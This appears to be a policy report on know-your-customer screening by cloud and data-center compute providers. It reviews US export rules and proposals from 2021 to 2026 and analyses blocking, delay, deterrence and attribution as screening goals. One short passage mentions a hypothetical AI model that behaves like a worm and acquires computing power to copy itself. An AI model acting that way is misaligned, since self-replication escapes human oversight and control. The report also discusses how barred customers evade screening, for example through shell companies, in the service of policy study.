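# Blocking, delay, deterrence and attribution as goals of customer screening by compute providers

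## What compute providers check, and what the rules require

Compute providers, usually cloud companies or data-center operators, rent out computing power. They screen customers to find out who is renting it. They identify customers, verify what customers tell them, check names against government lists, track how much computing power each customer uses, and keep records. Banks call the same work know-your-customer, or KYC, and writers on AI policy have borrowed the name. The US government has been drafting rules on customer screening since 2021, first with foreign hackers in mind and later mainly Chinese AI developers.

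### Why an export control on chips misses people who rent them

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, wired closely together and running for weeks or months. Few developers can afford to own such a system, so most rent computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) estimated that the computing power used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than the price of the same chip performance fell. They judged it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centers.

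Renters send programs and data over a network to chips in a data center and get the results back. US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, deal with the movement of goods. They cover shipping a chip out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to someone else within a foreign country. A Chinese developer who rents time on chips in Malaysia, for example, does none of these things.

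The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the export rules. It concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to those rules, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a data center from giving remote access to its chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

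Regulators might like that a provider can switch off rented access at any time and already knows how much each customer uses. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, or control what the buyer does with it. Egan and Heim relied heavily on this difference when they proposed screening as a more precise instrument than a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access. They opposed a ban partly because it might push Chinese developers towards domestic chips or providers elsewhere.

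### The steps of screening

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal for compute providers on US banking rules. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, US financial institutions must run a customer identification program, assess risks, examine higher-risk customers more closely, identify and verify the beneficial owners of corporate customers (the people who ultimately own or control them), monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. The proposal has a counterpart to nearly every one of these duties.

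The scheme starts with a threshold because in-depth checks on everyone who rents a few chips would create a lot of paperwork and yield little information. Egan and Heim measured the threshold in total operations, meaning all the arithmetic that rented chips perform for a customer over time. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total from billing data without looking at customers' code. The suggested starting level was the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. In 2023 only a handful of models would have qualified. But training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months, and if that pace had continued, the largest training runs would have grown between eightfold and 64-fold in the next three years (an illustrative calculation). A threshold left at its 2023 level would by now catch many more developers.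 Egan and Heim expected this kind of growth and wanted regular reviews, though they noted that better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result, could be a reason to lower the threshold instead.

A customer on track to exceed the threshold has to identify itself. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents, along with the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it also collects dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. Egan and Heim used the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner: anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

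The provider then checks these statements against government registries at home and abroad. This should be easy for an ordinary company, because its bank has already asked for the same documents. A shell company is harder to verify, since its registration may be genuine yet contain nothing about the people behind it. Egan and Heim had some hope that a new US rule would help. From January 2024, it would require companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies from the reporting duty, which removed much of that help.

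The provider also asks what the computing power is for and, if the customer plans to rent it out again, who the next users are. Answers about purpose are difficult to check. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential" computing services that prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. Training a model and running a finished one can both use a lot of computing power, so the provider can't tell from volume alone which one a customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggested looking at what the provider already knows from the order: the type of cluster, how its chips connect to one another, and the number of chip-hours. These details are clues, and Egan and Heim left better verification to further research.

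The provider then compares the customer and its owners with the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties whose purchases of US goods need a license. The government would also define high-risk profiles, and the provider would report customers who fit them. The suggested warning signs include owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, network addresses in that country or large data flows to it, unclear sources of funding, and requests for far more computing power than leading models normally need. Many innocent customers would show one or two of these signs, but this is less of a problem because fitting a profile would lead to a report, not an automatic refusal.

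Providers would monitor customers for as long as they rent. They would set warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, start the checks before the customer reached it, and watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. Egan and Heim worried that a developer might avoid detection by dividing a large project among several accounts or providers. Some bank customers do something similar, known as structuring. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so these customers split their transactions into smaller ones. A single provider can look for one customer posing as many, but it can't see what its competitors are renting out. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information, if necessary through cryptographic methods that reveal only the names two lists have in common, though they acknowledged that US antitrust law might be an obstacle.

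They did not think large customers would be hard to spot. A customer who wants thousands of connected chips has to order them well in advance, usually through a sales team, and the provider may already run something like a know-your-customer (KYC) check to make sure the customer can pay.

The provider records each decision to supply or deny computing power above the threshold. It refuses customers whom the law bars, and it cuts off a customer who reaches the threshold without having completed the checks. The government could also order it to pause or end service to a customer that had broken the rules. Egan and Heim recommended denying above-threshold computing power to parties on the Entity List unless they had a license. They explicitly did not propose extending the prohibition to anyone else, and they wanted the government to learn from the reports before restricting other customers further.

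Bank screening relies partly on international institutions that have no equivalent in computing. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments set up in 1989, sets international standards for banks, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Bank screening is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected a much lighter burden for computing because they assumed that only a few customers of a few very large companies would ever cross the threshold.

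### The 2021 order and the unfinished rule of 2024

The US government already had a screening order when Egan and Heim wrote. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to require US providers of infrastructure as a service (rented processing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software) to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records about them. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets. Because a hacker may need only one server, the order had no threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed. They suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone and deeper checks for the largest users.

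An executive order of this sort instructs an agency to act, and cloud companies have no obligations under it until the agency issues a regulation. Commerce took three years to publish a full proposal. Its proposed rule of January 29, 2024 would have required each US provider to run a written customer identification program, determine whether a customer or its beneficial owner was foreign, and collect the foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and network addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed their own programs. A second part of the proposal, which drew on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, would have required providers to report to Commerce whenever a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

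Commerce took comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024, but the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, which removed the stated basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the identification half of the proposal could still go ahead in principle. The administration seems not to have pursued it, and its screening requirements since then have come through export licenses for chips.

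### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The first of these requirements came in a rule that loosened export controls on AI chips. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The main limit is that a chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000. TPP, the export rules' measure of chip performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on.

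An exporter who wants case-by-case review must meet a list of conditions, several of which concern remote users. It must have the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, describe its KYC procedures, and must pass that description to BIS. The procedures must keep out remote users whom the export rules bar, such as foreign military and intelligence users and parties on the Entity List. The exporter must also list for BIS every intended remote user that is in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there.

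If the consignee rents the chips out, the exporter must also verify that the consignee will not transfer model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to any user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. The exporter must also verify that barred parties will not get remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the rule itself doesn't list documents to collect or set a standard of verification. It also puts the duty on the exporter, who may never deal with the remote users and must rely on what the consignee reports about them. BIS promises to confirm the accuracy of the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours for about 100 additional applications a year, or some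 17 minutes each, which can only cover filling in the forms.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

The next step dealt with Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration made this requirement part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters began to ask whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

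The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still needed a license to receive advanced computing chips. It also told bona fide data-center operators who were otherwise following the export rules that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips already in place. The guidance did not affect Chinese companies that rented computing power. A subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needed a license to take delivery of a server with these chips, but it could still buy time on someone else's.

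### The interim final rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on November 19, even though the comment period runs to January 19, 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) The release also attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency's own rule.

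Under the BIS rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and a company cannot escape it by deliberately not asking. The rule does not treat renting out a chip as exporting it, and Wiley concludes that the old position on cloud computing survives in a much narrower form.

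This threshold is set in aggregate TPP, which measures the capacity available at any moment, whereas the threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme counts the operations a customer uses over time. A customer who rents half as many chips for twice as long performs the same amount of computation but counts for half as much aggregate TPP.

The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid it just by spreading a customer over several buildings. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, two hypothetical sites that each supplied 7,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese companies would both be under the limit if they ran separately, but would exceed it together if they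 were linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

The requirement also applies after a chip is sold. An operator that bought chips for permitted customers needs a license to start supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it took no part in the original export. This holds even if the chip is inside a foreign-made server.

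Services that were already running get a grace period. A data center that supplied computing power above the threshold to companies from the listed countries before the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough. BIS reviews applications case by case, so any given outcome is hard to predict. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. Operators presumably relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they made many of those arrangements.

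The rule imposes a license requirement, and a data center must screen its customers to comply, because it cannot tell whether it needs a license without knowing where their ultimate parents are headquartered. BIS states that data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, to comply with the new control. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule does not prescribe a sequence of documents, registries and warning levels. A data center can largely choose how it investigates its customers, as long as it can defend its answer later.

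Egan and Heim recommended barring parties named on the Entity List. The November rule goes well beyond this by covering every company headquartered in a listed country, whether or not it is suspected of anything. The only exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed. To use the exception, a data center must know what its customer is doing with the chips, which is what providers find hardest to verify.

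The rule separately requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to someone else. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

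### Data centers in the United States, and the bills in Congress

The November rule appears to leave out chips that never leave the United States. Its license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS's summary refers to overseas data centers. If that reading is right, the new control does not cover a Chinese company renting from a data center in Virginia. The measure that would have required the Virginia operator to identify that company was proposed in January 2024 but has not been finalized.

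The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Commerce Department's export-control powers to remote access, so that the department could regulate the rental of chips directly instead of attaching conditions to their movement. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended, and passed a new one in January 2026. The bill does not seem to have become law. The November rule relies on the older power over goods. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar still described cloud access as a loophole in the export controls when they introduced a different bill on June 26, 2026.

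Gottheimer and Moolenaar's bill, the Cloud Security Act, is much more modest. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give American companies legal clarity when they do so.

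## Four goals and how to tell them apart

Governments and researchers want customer screening for several reasons, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on another. Most of these reasons fall under four goals: blocking, cost-raising and delay, deterrence, and attribution.

### Definitions

Blocking means preventing a barred customer from obtaining computing power, or cutting off its access once the provider discovers that it is barred. The provider has to change its behavior by turning away someone who would have paid, but blocking can succeed even if the customer never stops applying.

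Cost-raising and delay leave access possible but make it more expensive, smaller, less reliable or later. For example, a barred developer may have to rent through a broker at twice the price, or may find only a tenth of the chips it wanted. To measure success, an evaluator has to estimate what the developer would have got without screening, which nobody can observe directly.

Deterrence means causing someone not to attempt a violation because of the consequences they expect, usually legal ones such as a fine or a prison sentence. The would-be violator may be a renter, or a reseller or provider tempted to skip the checks. Egan and Heim give an example from banking. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but bank customers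 also became more evasive. The penalty seems to have deterred banks from ignoring the law, but not all of their customers from hiding money. A claim that a penalty deters should therefore specify whom it deters.

Attribution means establishing afterwards, to a stated standard of proof, who used the computing power and on whose behalf. The standard depends on what the government wants to do with the answer. An American prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The January 2021 order on cloud accounts sets a lower standard for restricting a foreign person's accounts. According to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), a notice seeking public comments on how to carry out the order, the Commerce Secretary needs only "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the person has a pattern of obtaining or offering American cloud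 services for malicious use. The same records might therefore justify a restriction but be insufficient for a conviction. An investigator who can name the contractor who opened an account, but not the client who paid the contractor, hasn't established on whose behalf the computing power was used.

| Goal | Whose behavior must change | When the benefit arrives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
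| Blocking | The provider, which must refuse the customer or cut it off | At the refusal or cut-off, for as long as the customer finds no other source | The barred customer gets no computing power from a stated group of providers during a stated period |
| Cost-raising and delay | The barred customer, who must take a slower, smaller or more expensive route | During the delay, or for as long as the extra cost lasts | The customer gets less, pays more or starts later than it would have without screening |
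| Deterrence | The would-be violator, who may be a renter, a reseller or a provider | Before any attempt | Someone who wanted to break the rules, and could have tried, does not try because they expect punishment |
| Attribution | The provider, which must verify identities and keep records, and the investigators who use them | After the misuse, possibly years later | Investigators can show who used the computing power, and for whom, to the standard of proof they need |

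### A refusal that costs three months

Suppose a provider refuses a barred developer, who spends three months finding another provider with weaker checks and then rents the same number of chips at the same price. The first provider can truthfully report that it blocked the customer, but a government that wanted to stop the developer from training a model has gained only a three-month delay. The table therefore defines successful blocking for a stated group of providers and a stated period. A provider's count of refusals can't show how many customers went without computing power, because the provider doesn't know whether they rented it elsewhere.

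The value of a three-month delay depends on the customer's plans. A developer whose training run takes six months will finish after nine. A hacker who wants to disrupt an election may miss it, in which case the delay does as much good as a permanent refusal. It still makes sense to call this a delay, because the same checks would not have stopped a hacker without a deadline.

Cutting off an existing customer can also delay its work rather than end it, because the customer keeps whatever it has already computed, which may include a partly trained model. If the provider cuts the customer off when training is 90 percent complete, the customer has to find only the last tenth of the computing power elsewhere.

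### Giving up because the checks look too strong

Some barred customers may never apply, because they expect the provider to catch them and turn them away. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence by denial and punishment* (1959), written about nuclear strategy, used the term for discouraging an attacker by making the attack seem likely to fail. It distinguished this from deterrence by punishment, where the attacker expects to suffer for the attack even if it succeeds. Snyder returned to the subject at book length in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

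In *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita uses Snyder's work to compare deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. Punishment is generally less likely to follow an attack than denial is, but it does more damage, and the attacker has more trouble estimating that damage in advance. Screening probably has a similar pattern. A barred applicant is likely to be refused, which wastes little more than their time, and less likely to be prosecuted, which could end their career. But punishment is uncertain for different reasons in the two cases. A nuclear power may hesitate to retaliate because its enemy can strike back, while prosecutors have to find the offender and get them into court.

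Yamashita also gives a formula, which comes from the political scientist Alexander George, for when an attacker will hold back:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability of retaliation, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker expects, and B is the benefit of a successful attack. For example, if B is 10 and C and R add up to 30, the attacker holds back once p is above one quarter. The formula covers only two outcomes, retaliation and success, so it leaves out attempts that fail without retaliation, such as an application that a provider refuses without telling anyone.

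A slightly different formula can keep failure and punishment apart. Let B be the value of the computing power to a barred customer, f the chance that the attempt fails, c the cost of trying, q the chance of punishment, and L the loss that punishment would bring. A customer who cares only about expected gains and losses will try if

(1 − f)B > c + qL

Better blocking raises f, cost-raising raises c, and legal risk raises q or L. These goals can overlap, because better blocking can also discourage a customer from trying, which is called deterrence by denial. Suppose the computing power is worth $10 million, trying costs $1 million, and the attempt has a 20 percent chance of failing. Without any legal risk, the expected gain is $8 million, so the customer tries. If better checks raise the chance of failure to 95 percent, the expected gain falls to $500,000, which is less than the cost of trying,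 and the customer gives up even though nobody has threatened it.

Now suppose that the chance of failure is 80 percent and there is also a 10 percent chance of a $20 million penalty. The customer expects to gain $2 million and lose $3 million, so it doesn't try. It would have tried if it had faced only the stronger checks (a $2 million gain against a $1 million loss) or only the penalty (an $8 million gain against a $3 million loss). Neither was enough alone, so there's no right answer about which one deterred it. Snyder seems to have accepted this kind of overlap. Yamashita quotes him as writing, "An absolutely sharp distinction between the punishment and denial functions cannot be made".

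In clearer cases, one can ask what news would change the person's mind. Someone who would try after hearing of an easy way around the checks was deterred by denial, and someone who would try after hearing that prosecutors had stopped bringing such cases was deterred by punishment. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, a paper in the US Defense Department's technical library, describes a third possibility, in which an adversary holds back because success would come "at too high a price". That could mean a prison sentence or a broker's fee.

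These distinctions matter because fear of failure lasts only as long as people believe the checks work, while fear of punishment can survive weak checks if people still expect investigators to find them later. Below, "deterrence" on its own means deterrence by punishment. This report counts giving up because the checks look too strong as an effect of blocking, and giving up because access costs too much as an effect of cost-raising. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on military strategy, similarly treats the power to deny as both helping a state fend off an attack and influencing adversaries before they decide to launch one.

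### A known user beyond the reach of any court

Suppose investigators can prove that a particular foreign officer rented American servers for a cyberattack, but the officer's government will never hand the officer over. Attribution has succeeded without leading to punishment, and other officers may even conclude that they have nothing to fear.

The identification can still be useful. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, its January 2024 proposal for carrying out the 2021 order, the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that hackers who switch accounts make it harder to identify victims and to help them defend and repair their networks. An investigator who knows which servers an attacker used can look for other victims attacked from the same servers without needing a court. The Commerce Secretary could also order American providers to refuse the officer's future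 business.

The opposite problem arises when a court can order the company to identify a user but the company doesn't know who the user is. The 2024 proposal describes foreign resellers of American cloud services that might not record their customers' identities.

Egan and Heim also mention an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain computing power to copy itself. They want providers to verify that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. A provider could block such a program much as it blocks a person. But the threat of prison could deter only the people who built or released the program, and investigators would have to trace it back to them.

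### A barred user whom the provider lets in and watches

Egan and Heim preferred monitoring to a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access. A provider could go further than they proposed and, with the government's permission, let a barred user in and secretly watch what it does. The provider could block the user at any moment but hasn't. The user gets its computing power on time and at the normal price, and isn't deterred because it doesn't know that anyone is watching.

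Giving a barred user access while keeping records of who they are fails as blocking. It may work better than a refusal for attribution, since a refused user might go to a provider that keeps no records. An official who counts barred users with access would therefore rate the arrangement poorly, while one who counts users the government could later identify would rate it well. The risk is that the user finishes something dangerous before anyone decides to cut off access.

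### Four schemes that each achieve one goal

A screening scheme can achieve one goal and fail at another. This is easy to miss in real schemes, which usually have several goals at once, but four imaginary schemes illustrate it.

Under the first scheme, providers instantly check every applicant against a perfect list, refuse everyone on it, and delete every application. This blocks barred customers, who never get any computing power. It doesn't delay their access or make it more expensive, because they never get access. It doesn't deter them either, because applying is free and carries no penalty, so they apply every morning. And if a customer who is not on the list attacks a hospital, nobody can find out who it was, because the application has been deleted.

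Under the second scheme, providers require many documents and take 90 days to review them. Any decent forgery passes, forgers face no penalty, and the provider destroys the documents afterwards. The scheme delays barred customers by three months, but it doesn't block or deter any of them, and it leaves no record for tracing them later.

The third scheme has no checks. Anyone can rent chips in a minute at the normal price, and providers keep no records. But the law threatens barred customers with 20 years in prison, and most of them stay away because they wrongly believe that investigators can trace every account. The scheme therefore deters most barred customers without blocking, delaying or identifying the few who try, though the deterrence would probably not last.

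Under the fourth, providers let everyone in immediately and quietly keep accurate, verified records of who used what. Every barred user knows they live in a country that will not prosecute or extradite them. The government's only benefit is that it can later prove who was responsible for each attack.

None of these would be a sensible policy, but each is logically possible, so success at one goal doesn't prove success at another. A government that wants to claim a second benefit from the same checks needs separate evidence for it.

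### The goals in the official texts

In the 2021 order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules that would deter foreign hackers from using American cloud services and help investigate their transactions. The second aim is attribution. The department explained in its notice that hackers destroy the evidence and move to other services. Investigators then find it very hard to track them in time, especially if the provider lacks current records of its customers and anyone they sublet to.

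The word "deter" is harder to interpret, because the government often uses it for things other than punishment. In the 2021 notice, the department asked whether providers could "further deter" hackers from getting replacement accounts by adding checks, such as having a third party vouch for a customer. Vouching would make a new account slower to get, or impossible for a hacker who can't find anyone to vouch. In the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes orders to prohibit or restrict accounts as "special measures to deter" foreign hackers, although prohibiting accounts is blocking by the definitions above.

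The main problem described in the 2024 proposal is that hackers are hard to track because they can replace their accounts quickly and easily. The obvious purpose of identifying them is attribution, but this problem also suggests a goal of delay, which the proposal's summary doesn't list among its aims. For example, if each new account took two weeks to open, a hacker who needed ten in succession would wait 20 weeks. Some commenters on the 2021 notice objected that identity checks would be ineffective because hackers are savvy enough to avoid them. If the commenters are right, the checks will not block many hackers and will often record false names, but they could still slow hackers down.

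The proposal would also have let providers apply for an exemption from the customer identification requirements if they had a good enough security program for deterring abuse. This would have put deterrence in competition with attribution, because an exempt provider might stop more attacks than its competitors and still have no verified name to give investigators when an attack succeeded. Some commenters opposed any exemptions.

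In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated a blocking goal much more directly, writing in its rule on chips for China that the required KYC procedures were to "screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". Other conditions in the rule have a different purpose. For example, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to US customers. BIS wanted the conditions to help keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A cap on quantity reduces access without preventing it, which is a form of cost-raising, though it works through export volumes rather than checks on customers.

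The official statements about the November 2026 rule set at least two different standards. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to stop companies from getting around the chip controls. Taken literally, that means the rule fails if even one company gets around them. In the rule's summary, the Bureau also uses the word "prevent", but says the new data-center restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on US chips, which is a much easier standard to meet. If a company trained its model a year late, or with half the computing power it wanted, the rule would succeed under the second standard and fail under the first. The second standard also fits the rule's design better, since the new data-center control allows remote access up to its threshold.

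The November rule also contains threats, aimed mainly at parties other than renters. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider responding with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. This kind of deterrence could work even if Chinese developers did not fear US law at all, because a government in Southeast Asia, for example, might police its own data centers more strictly for fear of losing access to chips.

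### Visibility into AI development

Egan and Heim also wanted screening to show the government who is developing the most advanced AI and how fast the field is moving. They hoped it would give warning of sudden advances, build regulators' expertise, and let officials check whether leading companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments. They also thought it could help establish how many data centers were equipped for large training runs. By the estimate they cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had the 10 megawatts of capacity needed for such a run, but only a minority of these housed specialized AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many.

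Visibility and attribution can use the same records for different purposes. In attribution, an investigator traces a particular misuse back to the person responsible. Visibility is useful while development is still going on, even if no misuse has occurred, and the government often doesn't need names or courtroom proof. A report that the number of customers training very large models had doubled since last year would be valuable even if it named none of them, but it wouldn't help trace a cyberattack. Conversely, if providers kept every customer's identity in a sealed file that investigators could open only after an attack, attribution would be possible, but regulators would learn nothing about trends in AI until something went wrong.

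The two goals also call for different thresholds. Egan and Heim acknowledged that in-depth checks on only the largest users would miss some dangerous uses, since smaller models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons and more targeted cyberattacks. A government that wants to follow the frontier of AI can accept that gap, but one that wants to identify who carried out an attack using only a few rented servers needs records on small customers too.

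## Blocking access

Screening blocks a barred customer only if every provider refuses it. If one provider accepts, the earlier refusals may still have delayed the customer or left useful records. Evasion therefore undermines blocking more than it undermines delay, deterrence or attribution.

### Ten applications to ten providers

Suppose each provider refuses a barred customer with probability d, and the providers decide independently. The customer fails completely only if all n of its applications fail, so its chance of at least one acceptance is

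1 − dⁿ

If each provider independently refuses a barred customer 90 percent of the time, and the customer applies to ten providers, the chance that at least one will accept is about 65 percent. To keep that chance to 10 percent, each provider would have to refuse barred customers about 99 percent of the time.

Now suppose that all ten providers use the same database and method, and always reach the same decision. If the first provider rejects a customer, the other nine will too, so the customer's chance of getting access stays at 10 percent however many providers it applies to.

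Each provider refuses 90 percent of barred applicants in both cases, so a regulator who saw only the refusal rates couldn't tell the cases apart. Ten percent of attempts to evade screening succeed in both, but 65 percent of barred customers get through in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

Real providers are somewhere in between. They check the same government lists, so they would probably all refuse a company on the Entity List that applied under its own name. They are more likely to disagree about an unlisted company with unclear owners. The information sharing that Egan and Heim proposed would make their decisions more alike, which helps against customers who keep trying. But a disguise good enough to beat a shared check would work with every provider.

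### Nine true alarms and 200 false ones

Providers could refuse more people, but most of those they refused would be innocent. If 10 of 10,000 customers are misusers, a check that catches 90 percent of misusers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else will flag 9 misusers and about 200 innocent customers. Only about one in 23 flagged customers would be a misuser.

A provider that refused everyone it flagged would turn away 22 honest customers for each misuser. It could instead investigate everyone it flagged, at some expense, or loosen the check, which would let more misusers through.

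Shared decisions are the best way to stop repeated attempts, but they also make false alarms most harmful. If providers judge independently, an innocent customer refused by one can try another, and only 1 in 2,500 innocent customers would be refused by both. If every provider makes the same decision, the 200 innocent customers who are refused lose access everywhere, unless someone hears their appeals.

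### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

Nobody seems to have run a large experiment on how compute providers treat suspicious customers. The closest evidence comes from finance, where three political scientists posed as customers.

*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reports two experiments on firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify their customers, so that criminals can't hide behind shell companies. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to incorporate confidentially, and emailed 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States. They randomly varied what the emails said. In the baseline version, the sender was a citizen of a low-corruption country. In others, the sender worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country,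 or was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Some emails offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the wider project, reports a total of 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms. In 48 percent of their replies, the firms failed to ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for none. The table gives the main results as shares of the emails sent. "Full identification" means notarized or certified photo documents, and "some" means anything less.

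| Customer in the email | Offer, no identification | Offer, some identification | Offer, full identification | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International firms: neutral | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| International firms: offers extra payment | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| International firms: corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| International firms: terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
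| US firms: neutral | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| US firms: terrorism risk | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 82.2% |

The terrorism profile made it harder to get an anonymous company, mostly because more firms ignored the email. The firms that did answer weren't much more careful. Internationally, the share of emails that led to a demand for full identification fell from 18.9 to 15.3 percent. The corruption profile also got fewer replies and fewer demands for full identification, and it was about as likely as the neutral customer to get an offer that required no identification.

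If each email has an independent chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts can be applied to these rates. The neutral customer and the customer with the corruption profile would each need eight emails for a better-than-even chance of an offer with no identification, and the customer with the terrorism profile would need 13.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich countries, and an untraceable company was about three times as hard to get in a tax haven. American firms were especially lax: of the 108 that made an offer to the neutral customer, 92 asked for no identification. Mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure cut the share of emails that drew an offer with no identification required from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, but it did not lead more firms to demand full identification. Reminding firms of the international standards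 had no significant effect.

A shell company is an obvious way for a barred customer to hide its identity from a compute provider. Incorporation firms can often set one up within days for less than a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the price of a large training run.

### The same test on banks

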